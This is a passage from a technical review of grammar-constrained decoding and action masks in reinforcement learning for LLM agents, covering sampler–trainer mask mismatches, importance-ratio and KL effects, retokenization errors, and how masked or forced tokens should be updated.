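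They tested both methods with Llama 3.1 8B on 1,000 function-calling examples, with outputs limited to 128 tokens. With 16 particles, the ordinary mask produced valid JSON calls 95.4 per cent of the time, while both new methods always did. The share of correct calls was 69.7 per cent with the ordinary mask and 71.6 per cent with the largest hidden Markov model. On database queries with 8 particles, the share of correct calls rose from 67.2 to 69.1 per cent. But with a single particle, the statistical method got only 56.2 per cent of the queries right, compared with 59.8 per cent for the ordinary mask.

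The budget check added almost no computation to masking, whereas the hidden Markov model made generation 3 to 10 times slower than without a constraint. An improvement of two percentage points is modest for that slowdown. The gain would probably be larger if the mask forbade calls that the model was likely to make, as a safety mask does.

Özgü and colleagues propose a faster correction called SHIM. The masking engine's position in the grammar gives some information about how likely a valid ending is. SHIM trains a small model on 1,000 unconstrained outputs per grammar to estimate *c* from the position and the candidate token, then adds the logarithm of the estimate to the masked logits. On grammars for bit-vector expressions and database queries, SHIM's distributions were four to five times closer to the conditional distribution than masking's, measured by KL divergence. SHIM took at most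 1.25 times as long as masking, while ASAp took up to 20 times as long.

Many servers speed up generation with speculative decoding, in which a small model drafts several tokens and the large model accepts or rejects them. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (2026) proves that this procedure, combined with an ordinary mask, still samples from the token-masked distribution, so it does not by itself remove the distortion.

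During agent training, unlike in these experiments, a sampler can revise a tool call only until the harness runs it, because discarding a particle does not restore a folder that the call deleted. Corrections must therefore happen within a single call, unless the developer copies the whole sandbox for every particle. Sequential Monte Carlo also copies promising particles, so rollouts drawn from one set can share long stretches of text and give the learner less variety than the same number of independent rollouts.

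### When the mask forbids what the model would usually write

A mask can also exclude good outputs, either because its author forgot a case or because the engine can't check them. *The Alignment Problem in Constrained Code Generation* (Biagiola, Cesario et al., 2026) studied this with a constraint meant to let a model write only TypeScript programs that compile. The constraint does not support every feature of the language. For example, it does not allow a program to call a function defined further down.

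One task was to count the even and odd palindromes up to a limit. Without a constraint, Gemma 2 2B, Google's 2-billion-parameter model, called a helper function `isPalindrome` and defined it afterwards, which is legal TypeScript. With the constraint, the model could write `is` but not the rest of the name, because the function didn't exist yet. It completed the name as `isNaN`, a built-in function that tests whether a value is not a number. The program compiled but gave wrong answers. In other cases, the same substitution led the model to repeat itself until it ran out of time or tokens. Banning `delete_file` can lead a model to call `delete_folder` in the same way.

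Biagiola and colleagues compared constrained and unconstrained generation for six models on 159 programming problems, with ten runs per setting. Unconstrained generation solved more problems in nearly every setting, and in the two exceptions the difference was not significant. Qwen 2.5 32B solved 82.3 per cent without the constraint and 72.3 per cent with it. The constraint's type checker rejected 982 of the 4,231 programs by Gemma 2 2B that compiled. Part of the loss came from generation that hit its limits and from crashes in the constraint software. Training the models to fit the constraint narrowed the gap but did not always close it.

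The researchers then switched to TOML, a simple format for configuration files, for which they could write a complete grammar. They also wrote versions with one feature missing. The table shows the percentage of outputs that exactly matched the reference:

| Constraint | Gemma 2, 2B | Qwen 2.5, 32B | Qwen3-Coder-Next, 80B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.3 | 40.3 | 62.5 |
| Complete grammar | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
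| No comments | 48.1 | 41.3 | 62.5 |
| No space before the equals sign | 28.6 | 39.7 | 1.9 |

With the complete grammar, the smallest model improved greatly and the largest stayed the same, as one would expect if a mask only removes errors. Comments did not matter. But forbidding an optional space, which doesn't affect the file's meaning, almost completely disabled the largest model. It exceeded the 60-second limit in 86.5 per cent of attempts, compared with 8.3 per cent without a constraint, so a longer limit might have reduced the damage. Still, the result shows that the damage depends on how strongly the model favours the forbidden token, and the token's meaning may have little to do with it.

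A safety mask excludes likely outputs on purpose, so it carries the same risk. A model learning under such a mask can produce rollouts full of repetition and cut-off calls, which earn no reward and reveal little about the task. Developers can check for this before training by comparing how often the model finishes harmless tasks with and without the mask. When training on masked samples, Tuccio and colleagues add variety by including in each group of samples the best output from beam search, which follows several candidate texts at once and so finds likely valid outputs that ordinary sampling may miss.

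### Does a required format harm reasoning?

A schema may also make a model reason worse, and researchers disagree about how much of that harm comes from the mask. According to *Capacity, Not Format* (Fan, 2026), Tam and colleagues reported in 2024 that models reasoned worse when instructed to answer in formats such as JSON, and that stricter formats did more harm. Yuan and colleagues replied in 2026 with a causal inference analysis that found no effect of the format in 43 of 48 scenarios.

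According to *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026), CRANE (Banerjee and colleagues, 2025) proves that if a grammar permits only a finite set of answers and no reasoning before them, the model can solve only problems that fixed-depth circuits can solve. CRANE adds rules to the grammar that leave room for reasoning. Structural tags do much the same for tool calls by constraining only the call.

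Lee and colleagues measured the effects of the mask and the format instructions separately. They gave six open-weight models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, problems in mathematics, science and logic. Asking for a format in the prompt lowered accuracy by 3.9 percentage points on average, and adding a mask lowered it by a further 1.6. In 36 of the 39 combinations of model, task and format with a significant effect, the effect was already present without a mask. Letting the model answer freely and then reformat its answer in a second pass recovered most of the loss.

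Three newer closed models, Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, lost almost nothing or improved without a mask. With a mask, GPT-5.4 nano did well in JSON but much worse in other formats. On mathematics problems in XML, its accuracy fell by 59 points because it filled the answer field with placeholders such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints". The average effect of a mask is therefore a poor guide to its effect on a particular model with a particular grammar. Lee and colleagues warn against applying their results to function calling, where a grammar controls more than the presentation.

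Much of the disagreement between Fan's results and theirs comes from a limit on answer length. On difficult mathematics problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 fell from 88.7 to 52.5 per cent when the prompt asked for JSON, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 stayed at about 89 per cent. Fan's schema required many fields, and 49 per cent of Haiku's answers hit the limit of 2,048 tokens. With a limit of 8,192, Haiku reached 84.0 per cent, so most of its loss came from running out of space. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points without hitting the limit, so space was not the only cause. Fan did not test grammar masks, so these figures concern instructions and the settings of commercial interfaces.

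When Fan forced GPT-4o mini to submit its answer as a function call, the model wrote the arguments without reasoning first. It solved 10 per cent of the problems, compared with 60 per cent when it reasoned freely. When the model could choose whether to call the function, it usually answered in plain text and solved 57 per cent.

A drop this large would leave a learner with far fewer successes. If every problem were equally hard, 43 per cent of groups of eight forced rollouts would contain no correct answer, compared with less than 0.1 per cent of groups in which the model reasons freely. Real problems vary in difficulty, which would raise both figures. When every rollout in a group fails, all earn the same reward, so every advantage is zero and the group contributes nothing to the policy gradient.

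## Must the trainer apply the same mask as the sampler?

If an update uses masked probabilities, the trainer must apply exactly the same mask as the sampler. The proof for masked policies assumes that one policy both draws the tokens and receives the update, but language-model training splits this work between two programs. A sampler such as vLLM or SGLang generates the rollouts, and a trainer built on a library such as Megatron-LM then recomputes the probability of every token and updates the parameters. The grammar engine runs on the sampler's side, so unless a developer passes the mask to the trainer, the trainer computes the full policy's probabilities for tokens that the masked policy produced.

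Training continues without any error message when this happens. The effect on the model depends on which probabilities end up in the importance ratio.

### What a missing mask does to the importance ratio

Suppose the grammar forces the token `folder` at one step of a `clean_folder` call, giving it a masked probability of 1.0. The full policy might give it only 0.1, because the model is more likely to write `pattern` first. If the sampler records the masked probability and the trainer computes the full policy's probability, the importance ratio is 0.1 before any training update.

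Clipping then treats successes and failures differently. With ε = 0.2, the lower limit for the ratio is 0.8. If the rollout succeeded with an advantage of 0.75, a ratio of 0.1 makes the objective the smaller of 0.1 × 0.75 and 0.8 × 0.75, which is 0.075. The token still gets an upward push, but a tenth of the normal size. If the rollout failed with an advantage of −0.25, the objective is the smaller of −0.025 and −0.2. That is −0.2, a constant with zero gradient, so the token gets no push.

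The asymmetry adds up over a group of rollouts. Suppose all eight rollouts on a prompt reach this step with the same text, and two succeed and six fail. All eight contain the forced token, so it can't be the reason some succeeded, and with a ratio of 1 their pushes cancel exactly (2 × 0.75 − 6 × 0.25 = 0). With a ratio of 0.1, the six failures contribute nothing and the two successes leave a net upward push of 0.15. This repeats in every batch until the full policy gives the token a probability of about 0.8, when the failures begin to count again.

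There are four ways to combine the two programs' probabilities. The table shows what happens to a token that the sampler chose from several allowed ones, when the allowed mass Z is 0.1:

| Sampler records | Trainer computes | Starting ratio | Update after a success | Update after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| masked | masked | 1 | normal | normal |
| masked | full | 0.1 | one tenth | none |
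| full | masked | 10 | none | ten times normal |
| full | full | 1 | normal | normal |

The first row gives the masked gradient and the last gives the full-policy gradient. Hou and colleagues use the second combination on purpose, to train the full policy from masked samples. The third is the most dangerous, because failures count ten times and successes not at all. (A forced token escapes this, because its masked gradient is zero.)

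If the trainer omits the sampler's mask, safeguards against unstable updates can make the problem worse. *DeepSeek-V3.2* describes one that drops the policy-gradient term for a whole failed rollout if the current policy has moved too far from the sampler's, as measured by the average log ratio of old to new probability across all tokens. A forced token has probability 1 with the mask, so if its probability without the mask is 0.1, it adds 2.3 to the sum. Forty such tokens in a 400-token response raise the average by 0.23. Failed rollouts with many tool calls would then appear to come from a very different policy, and the safeguard could remove them while keeping the successes.

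### Errors that the usual monitors miss

A trainer can either use the old probability the sampler recorded or recompute it from the tokens with the old parameters. If a trainer without the mask recomputes it, the old and new probabilities in the ratio both come from the full policy. The ratio starts at 1 and everything looks normal, but the trainer is unintentionally computing a full-policy gradient.

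*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) shows how much damage a mismatch between sampler and trainer can do even without a mask. The two round numbers differently, so they assign slightly different probabilities to the same token under the same parameters. To isolate this effect, the researchers built VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit, and compared it with vLLM.

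One comparison used REINFORCE, a plain policy gradient algorithm, to train the 30-billion-parameter model Qwen3-30B-A3B. In the run with vLLM, the training reward began to fall after step 280, dropping from 0.574 to 0.255. The run with VeXact reached 0.753. With GRPO and a smaller model, VeXact kept the reward around 0.93. With vLLM, the reward fell to about 0.4 when the trainer used vLLM's probabilities, and eventually almost to zero when the trainer recomputed them.

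The difference in a token's log-probability was small on average and came close to 1.0 only for extreme tokens. Omitting the mask causes a far larger error. Our forced token is off by 2.3, and a similar error occurs at every step where the mask removes much of the probability.

The experiments also showed that the usual warning sign, a rise in the estimated KL divergence between the old and the current policy, can miss the problem. Two common estimates are K1, which is minus the logarithm of the importance ratio, and K3, which is K1 plus the ratio minus 1. When vLLM passed on its probabilities, both rose noticeably. When the trainer recomputed them, both stayed nearly flat for 700 steps while the reward was already falling. A missing mask should produce the same pattern. At a ratio of 0.1, K1 is 2.3 and K3 is 1.4, which is large enough to notice, but recomputation gives a ratio of 1, so both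 estimates are zero.

### DeepSeek's Keep Sampling Mask

DeepSeek met the problem with top-p and top-k sampling, which keep only the most probable tokens. These methods help training by keeping the sampler from drawing extremely unlikely tokens, which would then become targets for the update. But the sampler then has fewer possible actions than the trainer, and *DeepSeek-V3.2* states that this mismatch violates the principles of importance sampling and destabilises training.

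The Keep Sampling Mask method records which tokens survived truncation at each sampling step and restricts the current policy to the same tokens during training. The probability ratio between the current policy and the sampling policy then covers the same tokens for both.

Storing the set also keeps every sampled token inside the mask. If the trainer recomputed the mask instead, an early update step on a batch could lower a sampled token's probability enough to drop it from the current policy's top-p set, and the new mask would then give probability zero to a token that is in the rollout. The stored set stays constant within the batch, as the proof for masked policies requires, although the next batch will have a new set that depends on the updated parameters.

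DeepSeek reports that top-p sampling with this mask "effectively preserves language consistency" during reinforcement learning, meaning that the model doesn't start mixing languages. It gives no figures or comparison run to show what the stored mask contributed. DeepSeek's models also route each token through a few of many expert modules, and the sampler and trainer may choose different ones for the same input. DeepSeek therefore also records the sampler's routes and enforces them in training, a step it calls crucial for stability.

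### Pruning unlikely tokens in both programs

Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Vocabulary Pruning*, use a mask to reduce the rounding mismatch itself. If rounding changes each logit by at most ε_max, they show that the resulting error in a token's log-probability is bounded by

$$|\Delta_a| \le 2\,\epsilon_{\max}\,(1 - p_a)$$

where $p_a$ is the token's probability in the trainer. The bound shrinks to zero for near-certain tokens and is largest for rare ones. The errors also don't cancel out. A rare token is more likely to appear in a rollout when rounding happened to raise its probability in the sampler, so sampled rare tokens tend to look more probable there than in the trainer.

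If the trainer and sampler both apply the grammar, a forced token in a tool call has a masked probability of exactly 1 in each, so rounding can't affect its ratio.

Li and colleagues remove the rare tokens with a min-p mask, which keeps a token only if its probability is at least ρ times that of the most probable token. They set ρ to e⁻¹³, about 2.3 in a million. The sampler and the trainer each build the mask from their own logits, and the trainer computes the update from the masked probabilities. As with top-p, the trainer treats the set of kept tokens as fixed during backpropagation.

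The trainer sets forbidden logits to −50 instead of minus infinity. In low-precision arithmetic, multiplying a probability of zero by an infinite logarithm gives an invalid number that can ruin the update. A logit of −50 avoids this and still makes the probability effectively zero, since e⁻⁵⁰ is about 2 × 10⁻²². However, if the trainer's mask wrongly excludes a token that the sampler drew, minus infinity may cause a visible failure, while −50 only brings the token's importance weight close to zero and training continues. Li and colleagues add a check that would catch this case by discarding a whole rollout if any token has an importance weight below 10⁻⁴.

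If only the sampler applied a grammar, that check would discard a rollout for even one forced token to which the full policy gives a probability below 10⁻⁴.

The method was tested on Qwen3-14B-Base, a 14-billion-parameter model, with mathematical problems and responses of up to 16,384 tokens. The base algorithm was RLOO, which uses the other rollouts in a group as the baseline for each one. Training collapsed early without correction, but with pruning the divergence between sampler and trainer stayed stable. The best result came from combining pruning with masked importance sampling, which reweights the data and leaves out samples with extreme weights (this masking is unrelated to action masks). On AIME 2025, a set of competition problems, the combination scored 26.55 per cent above the best score that uncorrected RLOO reached before it collapsed.

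The gain came from the combination, and the baseline was a failing run, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of pruning. The experiment covers one model and one type of task. It supports using the same kind of truncation in the trainer and the sampler, but it provides little evidence about masks that remove likely tokens.

### Why the bias bound fails for grammars

Pruning changes the objective, because the trainer now maximises the reward of the masked policy. Li and colleagues bound the difference between the two policies' expected rewards:

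$$|J_{\text{masked}} - J_{\text{full}}| \le R_{\max} \cdot T \cdot (1 - Z_{\min})$$

$R_{\max}$ is the largest possible reward, $T$ is the number of tokens, and $Z_{\min}$ is the smallest probability mass the mask allows at any step. The distance between the masked and full distributions at each step is exactly $1 - Z$, where $Z$ is the mass allowed at that step, and the proof adds up these distances over all steps.

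For the paper's own mask, Z, the share of probability the mask keeps at a step, is almost 1 nearly everywhere. But with 16,384 tokens, the bound is informative only if the mask keeps more than 99.994 per cent of the probability at every step. Rewards lie between 0 and $R_{\max}$, so two policies' expected rewards can't differ by more than $R_{\max}$, and any bound above that is uninformative.

A strict grammar comes nowhere near this. If Z is 0.9 at each of 100 tokens, the bound is 100 × 0.1 = 10 $R_{\max}$, ten times the largest possible difference. Counting only the constrained steps, and using each step's own Z, tightens the bound when most of a rollout is free reasoning. But two forced tokens that each have probability 0.1 without the mask already add 1.8 $R_{\max}$.

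A sharper calculation doesn't make the bound useful. The distance between the two distributions over whole outputs is one minus the probability that the full policy would write a valid output. With Z at 0.9 for 100 steps, that probability is 0.9¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 38,000, so the masked and full policies can earn very different rewards. Truncating rare tokens changes the original objective only slightly, but a grammar that often overrides the model replaces it. A trainer that ignores such a grammar's mask optimises the full policy, which would rarely have produced the outputs it trains on.

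### Storing the mask or rebuilding it

To reproduce the sampler's mask, the trainer must either have a copy or recompute it. A mask needs one bit per vocabulary token, so with Llama 3.1's 128,000 tokens it takes 16 kilobytes per step. A 200-token tool call therefore needs 3.2 megabytes, which is manageable. Storing uncompressed masks for a 16,384-token response would take about 262 megabytes, so a top-p mask needs a more compact form, such as a list of the kept tokens.

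A grammar mask is easier to rebuild, because it depends only on the schema and the text so far. The trainer can feed the sampled tokens through the same engine and recover each mask. At the speed Dong and colleagues measured for XGrammar, 200 masks would take less than 4 milliseconds. The trainer must use the same schema, tokenizer and engine settings as the sampler, and apply the mask only at the steps where the sampler did. In vLLM's structured output code, the server allows every token at steps where the grammar doesn't apply, such as during reasoning, and again once the grammar has ended. If the server fell back to unconstrained generation, as NVIDIA's Dynamo may, a rebuilt mask could forbid a token that is in the rollout.

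Some masks can't be rebuilt later unless the harness saves the data behind them. Suppose that before each call, Ana's harness lists the log files that are safe to delete. That list depends on which programs are running at that moment, but the harness can save it, and it takes far less space than the mask it produces. Anything else that changes the logits also needs to be recorded, including the sampling temperature and the boost that MENTOR gives to useful tools.

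The order of masking and top-p matters too. In the earlier example with three tools, the full policy gives `delete_file` 0.90, `overwrite_file` 0.06 and `ask_user` 0.04. Suppose the sampler masks `delete_file` and then applies top-p with a limit of 0.8. After masking, the other two have probabilities of 0.60 and 0.40, so top-p keeps both. If the trainer applied top-p first, `delete_file` alone would reach the limit, and top-p would remove the other two. The mask would then remove `delete_file` and leave no tool to choose.

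NeMo RL, NVIDIA's reinforcement learning library, repeats the sampler's truncation in the trainer. Its module *nemo_rl.algorithms.logits_sampling_utils* applies top-k and top-p to the trainer's own logits and blocks gradients for the filtered tokens. Top-p requires sorting the vocabulary at every position, so the module processes tokens in chunks to avoid running out of memory. Its settings are top-k, top-p and temperature, so a developer who samples under a grammar would have to add that mask separately. Another open-source training framework, slime, lets developers supply their own rollout function. That function could apply a grammar, but the developer would still need to make sure that the loss uses it.

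### Which probabilities the server returns

A developer who passes the sampler's probabilities to the trainer needs to know whether they are masked. In vLLM, this depends on how the mask is set up. By default, the sampler computes the log-probabilities it returns before it applies a list of allowed tokens, a temperature or top-p. In a second mode, it computes them after all of these. The default also changed between versions, since the older sampler returned values that included penalties and temperature. An upgrade could therefore change what the recorded numbers mean even if the training code stays the same.

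Amazon's cloud company AWS, which adapted vLLM to its own chips, explains that standard vLLM sets the logits of tokens forbidden by a grammar to minus infinity before the sampler runs. Together, the two descriptions imply that vLLM's default log-probabilities include the grammar mask but not the temperature or top-p. The default values also omit an allowed-token list, because it acts inside the sampler. Two masks that forbid the same tokens can therefore produce different log-probabilities. If `ask_user` were a single token and the only one allowed, vLLM would return a log-probability of 0 for it under a grammar, but the logarithm of 0.04, which is −3.2, under an allowed-token list.

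AWS's own version also works differently, because the logits never leave the compiled program on the chip. The mask must therefore be passed through the model's forward call to a sampler on the same device. Findings about vLLM on a GPU may not apply to other setups.

A developer can check whether any server, including SGLang, applies the mask to the log-probabilities it returns by requesting an output in which the grammar forces a token that the model would rarely choose. If the log-probability returned for that token is zero, the server includes the mask, and if it is clearly negative, the server doesn't. The test has to use the same server version and settings as the training run.

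### Entropy and KL terms

The training objective often includes terms besides the reward, and these need the mask too. For example, PPO's entropy bonus encourages the policy to spread probability over forbidden tokens unless the bonus is computed from the masked policy. With the mask, the entropy is zero when only one token is allowed.

Suppose Ana's agent has learned to behave well, and its full policy now gives `ask_user` 0.90, `overwrite_file` 0.08 and `delete_file` 0.02. The gradient of the full entropy with respect to the three logits is −0.24, +0.17 and +0.07, so the entropy bonus makes the forbidden `delete_file` call more likely. That call never appears in a rollout, so it never loses reward. With the masked entropy, the gradient on the `delete_file` logit is zero.

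The choice is less clear for GRPO's penalty on drifting from a reference model. If the trainer masks both models, the penalty compares only how they divide probability among the allowed tokens, so the unmasked policy's probability of deleting files can drift without being penalized. If the trainer masks only the current policy, the exact penalty is larger by −log Z, where Z is the total probability the reference model gives the allowed tokens. Given the text so far, this amount doesn't depend on the parameters being trained, so it raises the reported penalty without changing the penalty's gradient on average.

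If the trainer leaves both models unmasked, the penalty keeps the probabilities of forbidden calls close to those of the reference model. This helps if the reference model was cautious, but it works against Ana if the reference model gave `delete_file` a probability of 0.90. To compute the penalty, the trainer has to sum over the whole vocabulary, because the masked sampler never draws forbidden tokens and an estimate from its samples would miss them.

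*DeepSeek-V3.2* uses such an estimate. For each sampled token, it calculates

$$\frac{\pi_\theta}{\pi_{\text{old}}}\left(\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}}{\pi_\theta} - 1\right)$$

The expression in brackets is the usual K3 estimate. DeepSeek multiplies it by the importance ratio because the tokens come from the old policy. Without this ratio, a token that is far less likely under the current policy than under the reference model can get an enormous weight. With it, the estimate is unbiased if the old policy could sample every token. When a mask removes some tokens, their terms are missing from the estimate. Because no term can be negative, the estimate is then too low, and moving probability from one masked tool to another adds nothing to it.

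### When a tool call becomes different tokens

Even with the right mask, the trainer can end up with the wrong tokens. In a simple training loop, the harness stores each parsed tool call as a message, then formats and tokenizes the whole conversation again before the next turn. Hugging Face's *Agentic RL* (2026) explains that the tokenizer always splits a given text the same way, which may not be how the model split it. When the two differ, the gradient applies to tokens the policy never sampled.

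NVIDIA's *On-Policy Corrections* gives an example in which a model writes "Skinny" as the tokens `_Ski` and `nny`, but tokenizing the text again may give a single token, or `_Skin` and `ny`. Formatting can cause a second error when the model writes a call on one line and the template that formats the conversation spreads it over several.

Both errors are worse under a mask. Suppose the sampler wrote the key `folder` as two tokens, `fo` and `lder`, and retokenizing the text merges them. The trainer then has one token but two stored masks, so every later mask applies to the wrong position, and one will soon forbid a token that is in the rollout. Rebuilding the masks from the new text avoids the misalignment but doesn't restore the sampler's probabilities, because the merged token had a different allowed mass. If the template has also added line breaks, a grammar that permits only one spacing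 rejects the call.

Constrained decoding may also make such sequences more common. An engine that excludes bridge tokens pushes the model to split text in unusual ways, which the tokenizer is likely to change.

Hugging Face's solution is to never re-encode decoded text. The training loop keeps the sampled tokens in a buffer and uses the decoded text only to decide which tool to run. It tokenizes only the tool's response, appends those tokens to the buffer, and excludes them from the loss because the model didn't write them. This works if adding a tool's response leaves the formatted conversation before it unchanged. Hugging Face checked 19 model families, and all but Qwen3 met this condition. Qwen3 needed a one-line change to its template. NVIDIA instead changes the server so that it replaces the re-encoded tokens with the original ones before each new turn.

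Neither method helps when an agent rewrites its own history. Coding agents summarise earlier turns when a conversation grows too long, and some templates delete old reasoning, so the model continues from text that is no longer what it sampled. NVIDIA recommends switching off the deletion of reasoning and describes training on edited histories as an open research question. Hugging Face suggests treating everything up to the last edit as part of the prompt and computing the loss only on what follows. Under this approach, several edits may leave only a few hundred usable tokens out of tens of thousands, and tool calls before the last edit, masked or not, do not contribute to the update.

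## Should masked and forced tokens receive policy-gradient updates?

If developers keep the mask on after training, the tokens it removes or forces need no policy-gradient updates. The masked gradient gives them none, and it is the exact gradient of the policy that will run. If they plan to remove the mask, the full policy has to learn to avoid forbidden tokens in some other way. The full-policy gradient is unreliable for this because it lowers a forbidden token's probability after a good rollout and raises it after a bad one. A separate loss with a fixed weight always pushes the probability down. These answers rest mostly on math, since researchers who train language models under a mask usually choose one kind of update without comparing it with the others.

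### The gradient of the allowed mass

As Hou and colleagues' derivation implies, the full-policy gradient for an allowed token equals the masked gradient plus an extra term, the gradient of log Z, where Z is the allowed mass. The derivative of log Z with respect to each logit is simple:

$$\frac{\partial \log Z}{\partial l_i} = \begin{cases} \pi'(i \mid s) - \pi(i \mid s) & \text{if token } i \text{ is allowed} \\ -\pi(i \mid s) & \text{if token } i \text{ is forbidden} \end{cases}$$

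The trainer multiplies the extra term by the advantage. In the four-action example, the term is [0.083, 0.083, −0.25, 0.083], so a positive advantage lowers the forbidden action's logit and a negative one raises it. This is a derivation, not an experimental result, and it ignores the effect of the network's shared parameters.

The extra term grows with the probability that the mask removes. In Ana's three-tool example, the mask forbids `delete_file`, the tool that the full policy strongly prefers. If the sampler draws `ask_user`, the gradients on the logits are:

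| | `delete_file` (forbidden) | `overwrite_file` | `ask_user` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-policy probability | 0.90 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Masked gradient | 0 | −0.60 | 0.60 |
| Gradient of log Z | −0.90 | 0.54 | 0.36 |
| Full-policy gradient | −0.90 | −0.06 | 0.96 |

If the rollout succeeds with an advantage of 0.75, the full-policy gradient pushes the `delete_file` logit down by 0.68. If it fails with an advantage of −0.25, the gradient pushes the logit up by 0.23, so an agent that asks the user and then fails at the task becomes more likely to delete files.

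If the full policy gave `delete_file` a probability of only 0.01, the push on its logit would shrink to a hundredth of the advantage, and the two gradients would be almost equal. The choice between them matters most when a mask blocks what the model would usually write, as safety masks often do.

### When the extra term cancels

The extra term's total effect in a given state depends on the sum of the advantages there, which averages zero if the baseline is exact. GRPO's group baseline guarantees this only where all the rollouts share the same text, such as at the first token of the response.

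Suppose eight rollouts answer the same prompt. Four reach the step where the mask forbids `delete_file`, and the other four do not. Half of the eight succeed, so each success has an advantage of 0.5 and each failure −0.5. If three of the four rollouts at the masked step succeed, their advantages add up to 1, and the extra term lowers the `delete_file` logit. If only one succeeds, the sum is −1, and the extra term raises the logit. The direction depends on whether rollouts that reach the step do better than the rest of their group, even though nothing about deleting files differs between the two cases.

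The full-policy gradient could work against safety. A mask that blocks the model's usual method may make the task harder, so rollouts where the mask intervenes may fail more often than others. The gradient would then make the forbidden call more probable at the steps where the mask intervenes most.

An exact baseline gives a better outcome. The term then cancels in the first update on a batch, but not in later ones. If we leave out clipping, the objective for one state is

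$$\sum_{a\ \text{allowed}} \pi'_{\text{old}}(a)\,\frac{\pi_\theta(a)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(a)}\,A(a) = \frac{Z_\theta}{Z_{\text{old}}} \sum_{a\ \text{allowed}} \pi'_\theta(a)\,A(a)$$

where $A(a)$ is the exact advantage of action $a$. The sum on the right is the expected advantage of the current masked policy. It starts at zero and becomes positive as the policy improves, and from then on, raising Z also raises the objective.

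Suppose that asking the user has an advantage of 0.6 and overwriting a file has an advantage of −0.4. At the initial masked probabilities of 0.40 and 0.60, the probability-weighted sum of these advantages is zero. Once the probability of asking reaches 0.50, the sum is 0.10, so the next update includes a small push against `delete_file`. A trainer with a very accurate estimate of each state's value would therefore get a mild but consistent push from the full-policy gradient, but GRPO has no such estimate.

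### Forced tokens

At a forced step the masked gradient is zero, so the full-policy gradient equals the extra term. If the full policy gives the forced token probability *p*, the gradient on that token's logit is 1 − *p*.

Updating forced tokens using the full policy's probabilities reinforces correct syntax in good rollouts and weakens it in bad ones. Suppose the grammar forces the key `folder`, to which the full policy gives a probability of 0.1. A failed rollout lowers the probability of `folder` and raises that of illegal alternatives such as `pattern`, although the key had nothing to do with the failure. Writing the only legal token can't change the expected return, so its exact advantage is zero. The error comes from giving it the advantage of the whole rollout.

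Forced tokens get the largest updates when the full policy gives them low probability. A forced token with a probability of 0.1 has a gradient nine times as large as one with a probability of 0.9. *Do Not Let Low-Probability Tokens Over-Dominate in RL for LLMs* (2025) reports that low-probability tokens can dominate training updates even without a grammar, and proposes reweighting advantages by token probability or isolating the low-probability tokens. The problem could be worse under a grammar, because a grammar can force a token with a probability of 0.001 in every rollout, while an ordinary sampler would rarely draw it.

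Forced tokens that the model would have written anyway have small gradients, but updating them may still do some harm. *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside* (2026) argues that at low-entropy positions, where the model is nearly certain of the next token, punishing tokens for a failed rollout adds noise and may damage the model's language without correcting the mistake in its reasoning. At positions where the model is uncertain, the same punishment can remove wrong branches.

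The model can still learn to avoid choices that lead to forced tokens when those tokens are left out of the update. In the `delete_folder` example, the agent chooses `delete` freely, and only `_folder` is forced. If deleting the folder ruins the task, the masked gradient lowers the probability of `delete`. The full-policy gradient does this too, but it also lowers the probability of `_folder` after `delete`. This raises the probability of `_file`, which would complete the forbidden tool's name.

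### Four ways to compute the update

A developer who samples under a mask has four main options. The table shows the direct effect of each on the logits of removed and forced tokens:

| Update | Removed tokens | Forced tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Masked gradient | none | none |
| Full-policy gradient | down after good rollouts, up after bad ones | up after good rollouts, down after bad ones |
| Full-policy gradient without forced steps | as above where the model had a choice, none at forced steps | none |
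| Masked gradient plus a loss on forbidden tokens | always down | always up |

### The case for the masked gradient

The masked gradient omits the term that depends on chance results elsewhere in the group, and it needs no special rule for forced tokens. Its drawbacks are that the trainer must apply the sampler's mask and that the model gets no direct signal against forbidden tokens.

Some related evidence comes from supervised training. In *Grammar-Forced Translation of Natural Language to Temporal Logic using LLMs*, English, Simon and colleagues (2025) trained a model to turn instructions for robots into logical formulas. At each step, they used a grammar and the correct formula so far to determine which tokens were legal, then set the logits of all other tokens to minus infinity before computing the loss. This left between 1 and 20 of the roughly 32,000 tokens in the vocabulary. As with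 the masked policy gradient, illegal logits received no gradient.

With 500 training examples, the new system translated 97.7, 91.5 and 85.0 per cent of the test instructions correctly on three benchmarks. NL2TL, an earlier system that used the same type of model and ordinary training, scored at best 93.0, 83.8 and 83.7 per cent. The gap was largest on the third benchmark with 2,000 examples, at 99.1 against 90.0 per cent. But the new system also applied the grammar when generating answers and used a different method to identify the objects and actions in each instruction, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the mask on training.

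English and colleagues also give two mathematical arguments, but neither is conclusive. They prove that the masked loss is never higher than the ordinary loss. This follows from removing competing tokens from the softmax and doesn't show that the model learns more. They also claim that masking reduces the average squared size of the gradient, which should speed up training.

That claim does not hold in general for gradients on the logits. Suppose the correct token has a probability of 0.01, one legal rival has 0.10, and 89 illegal tokens have 0.01 each. The squared length of the gradient is 1.00 without the mask and 1.65 with it, because the mask raises the rival's probability to 0.91. A mask can therefore enlarge an update when it concentrates probability on the wrong legal token.

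### Full-policy log-probabilities in GrammarRL

GrammarRL (Tuccio and colleagues) uses the grammar only to generate candidate outputs and computes every probability in the reward and the loss from the full policy.

The method trains the model without correct answers. For each input, the model samples three outputs under the grammar and adds the best output from beam search. A frozen copy of the original model then gives each output a direct reward, which measures how probable the output is given the input, and a reverse reward, which measures how well the frozen model could reconstruct the input from the output. Each output's advantage is its combined reward minus the average combined reward of the other three, and the loss multiplies this advantage by the output's log-probability under the full policy.

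Tuccio and colleagues use full-policy probabilities because a sequence that the model would almost never write without masking can still have a high masked probability.

One of their examples shows why this matters for the reward. The task was to translate English into glosses, which are written labels for signs in sign language. The frozen model gave `THE` a probability of 0.82 and began an output with it. The grammar then allowed only glosses that start with those letters, and the model wrote `THEREFORE-DESC` using tokens that had almost no probability under the full policy. The masked probability of such a sequence can be high because forced tokens count as certain, but the direct reward uses the full-policy probability, which is tiny, so it penalises the mistake.

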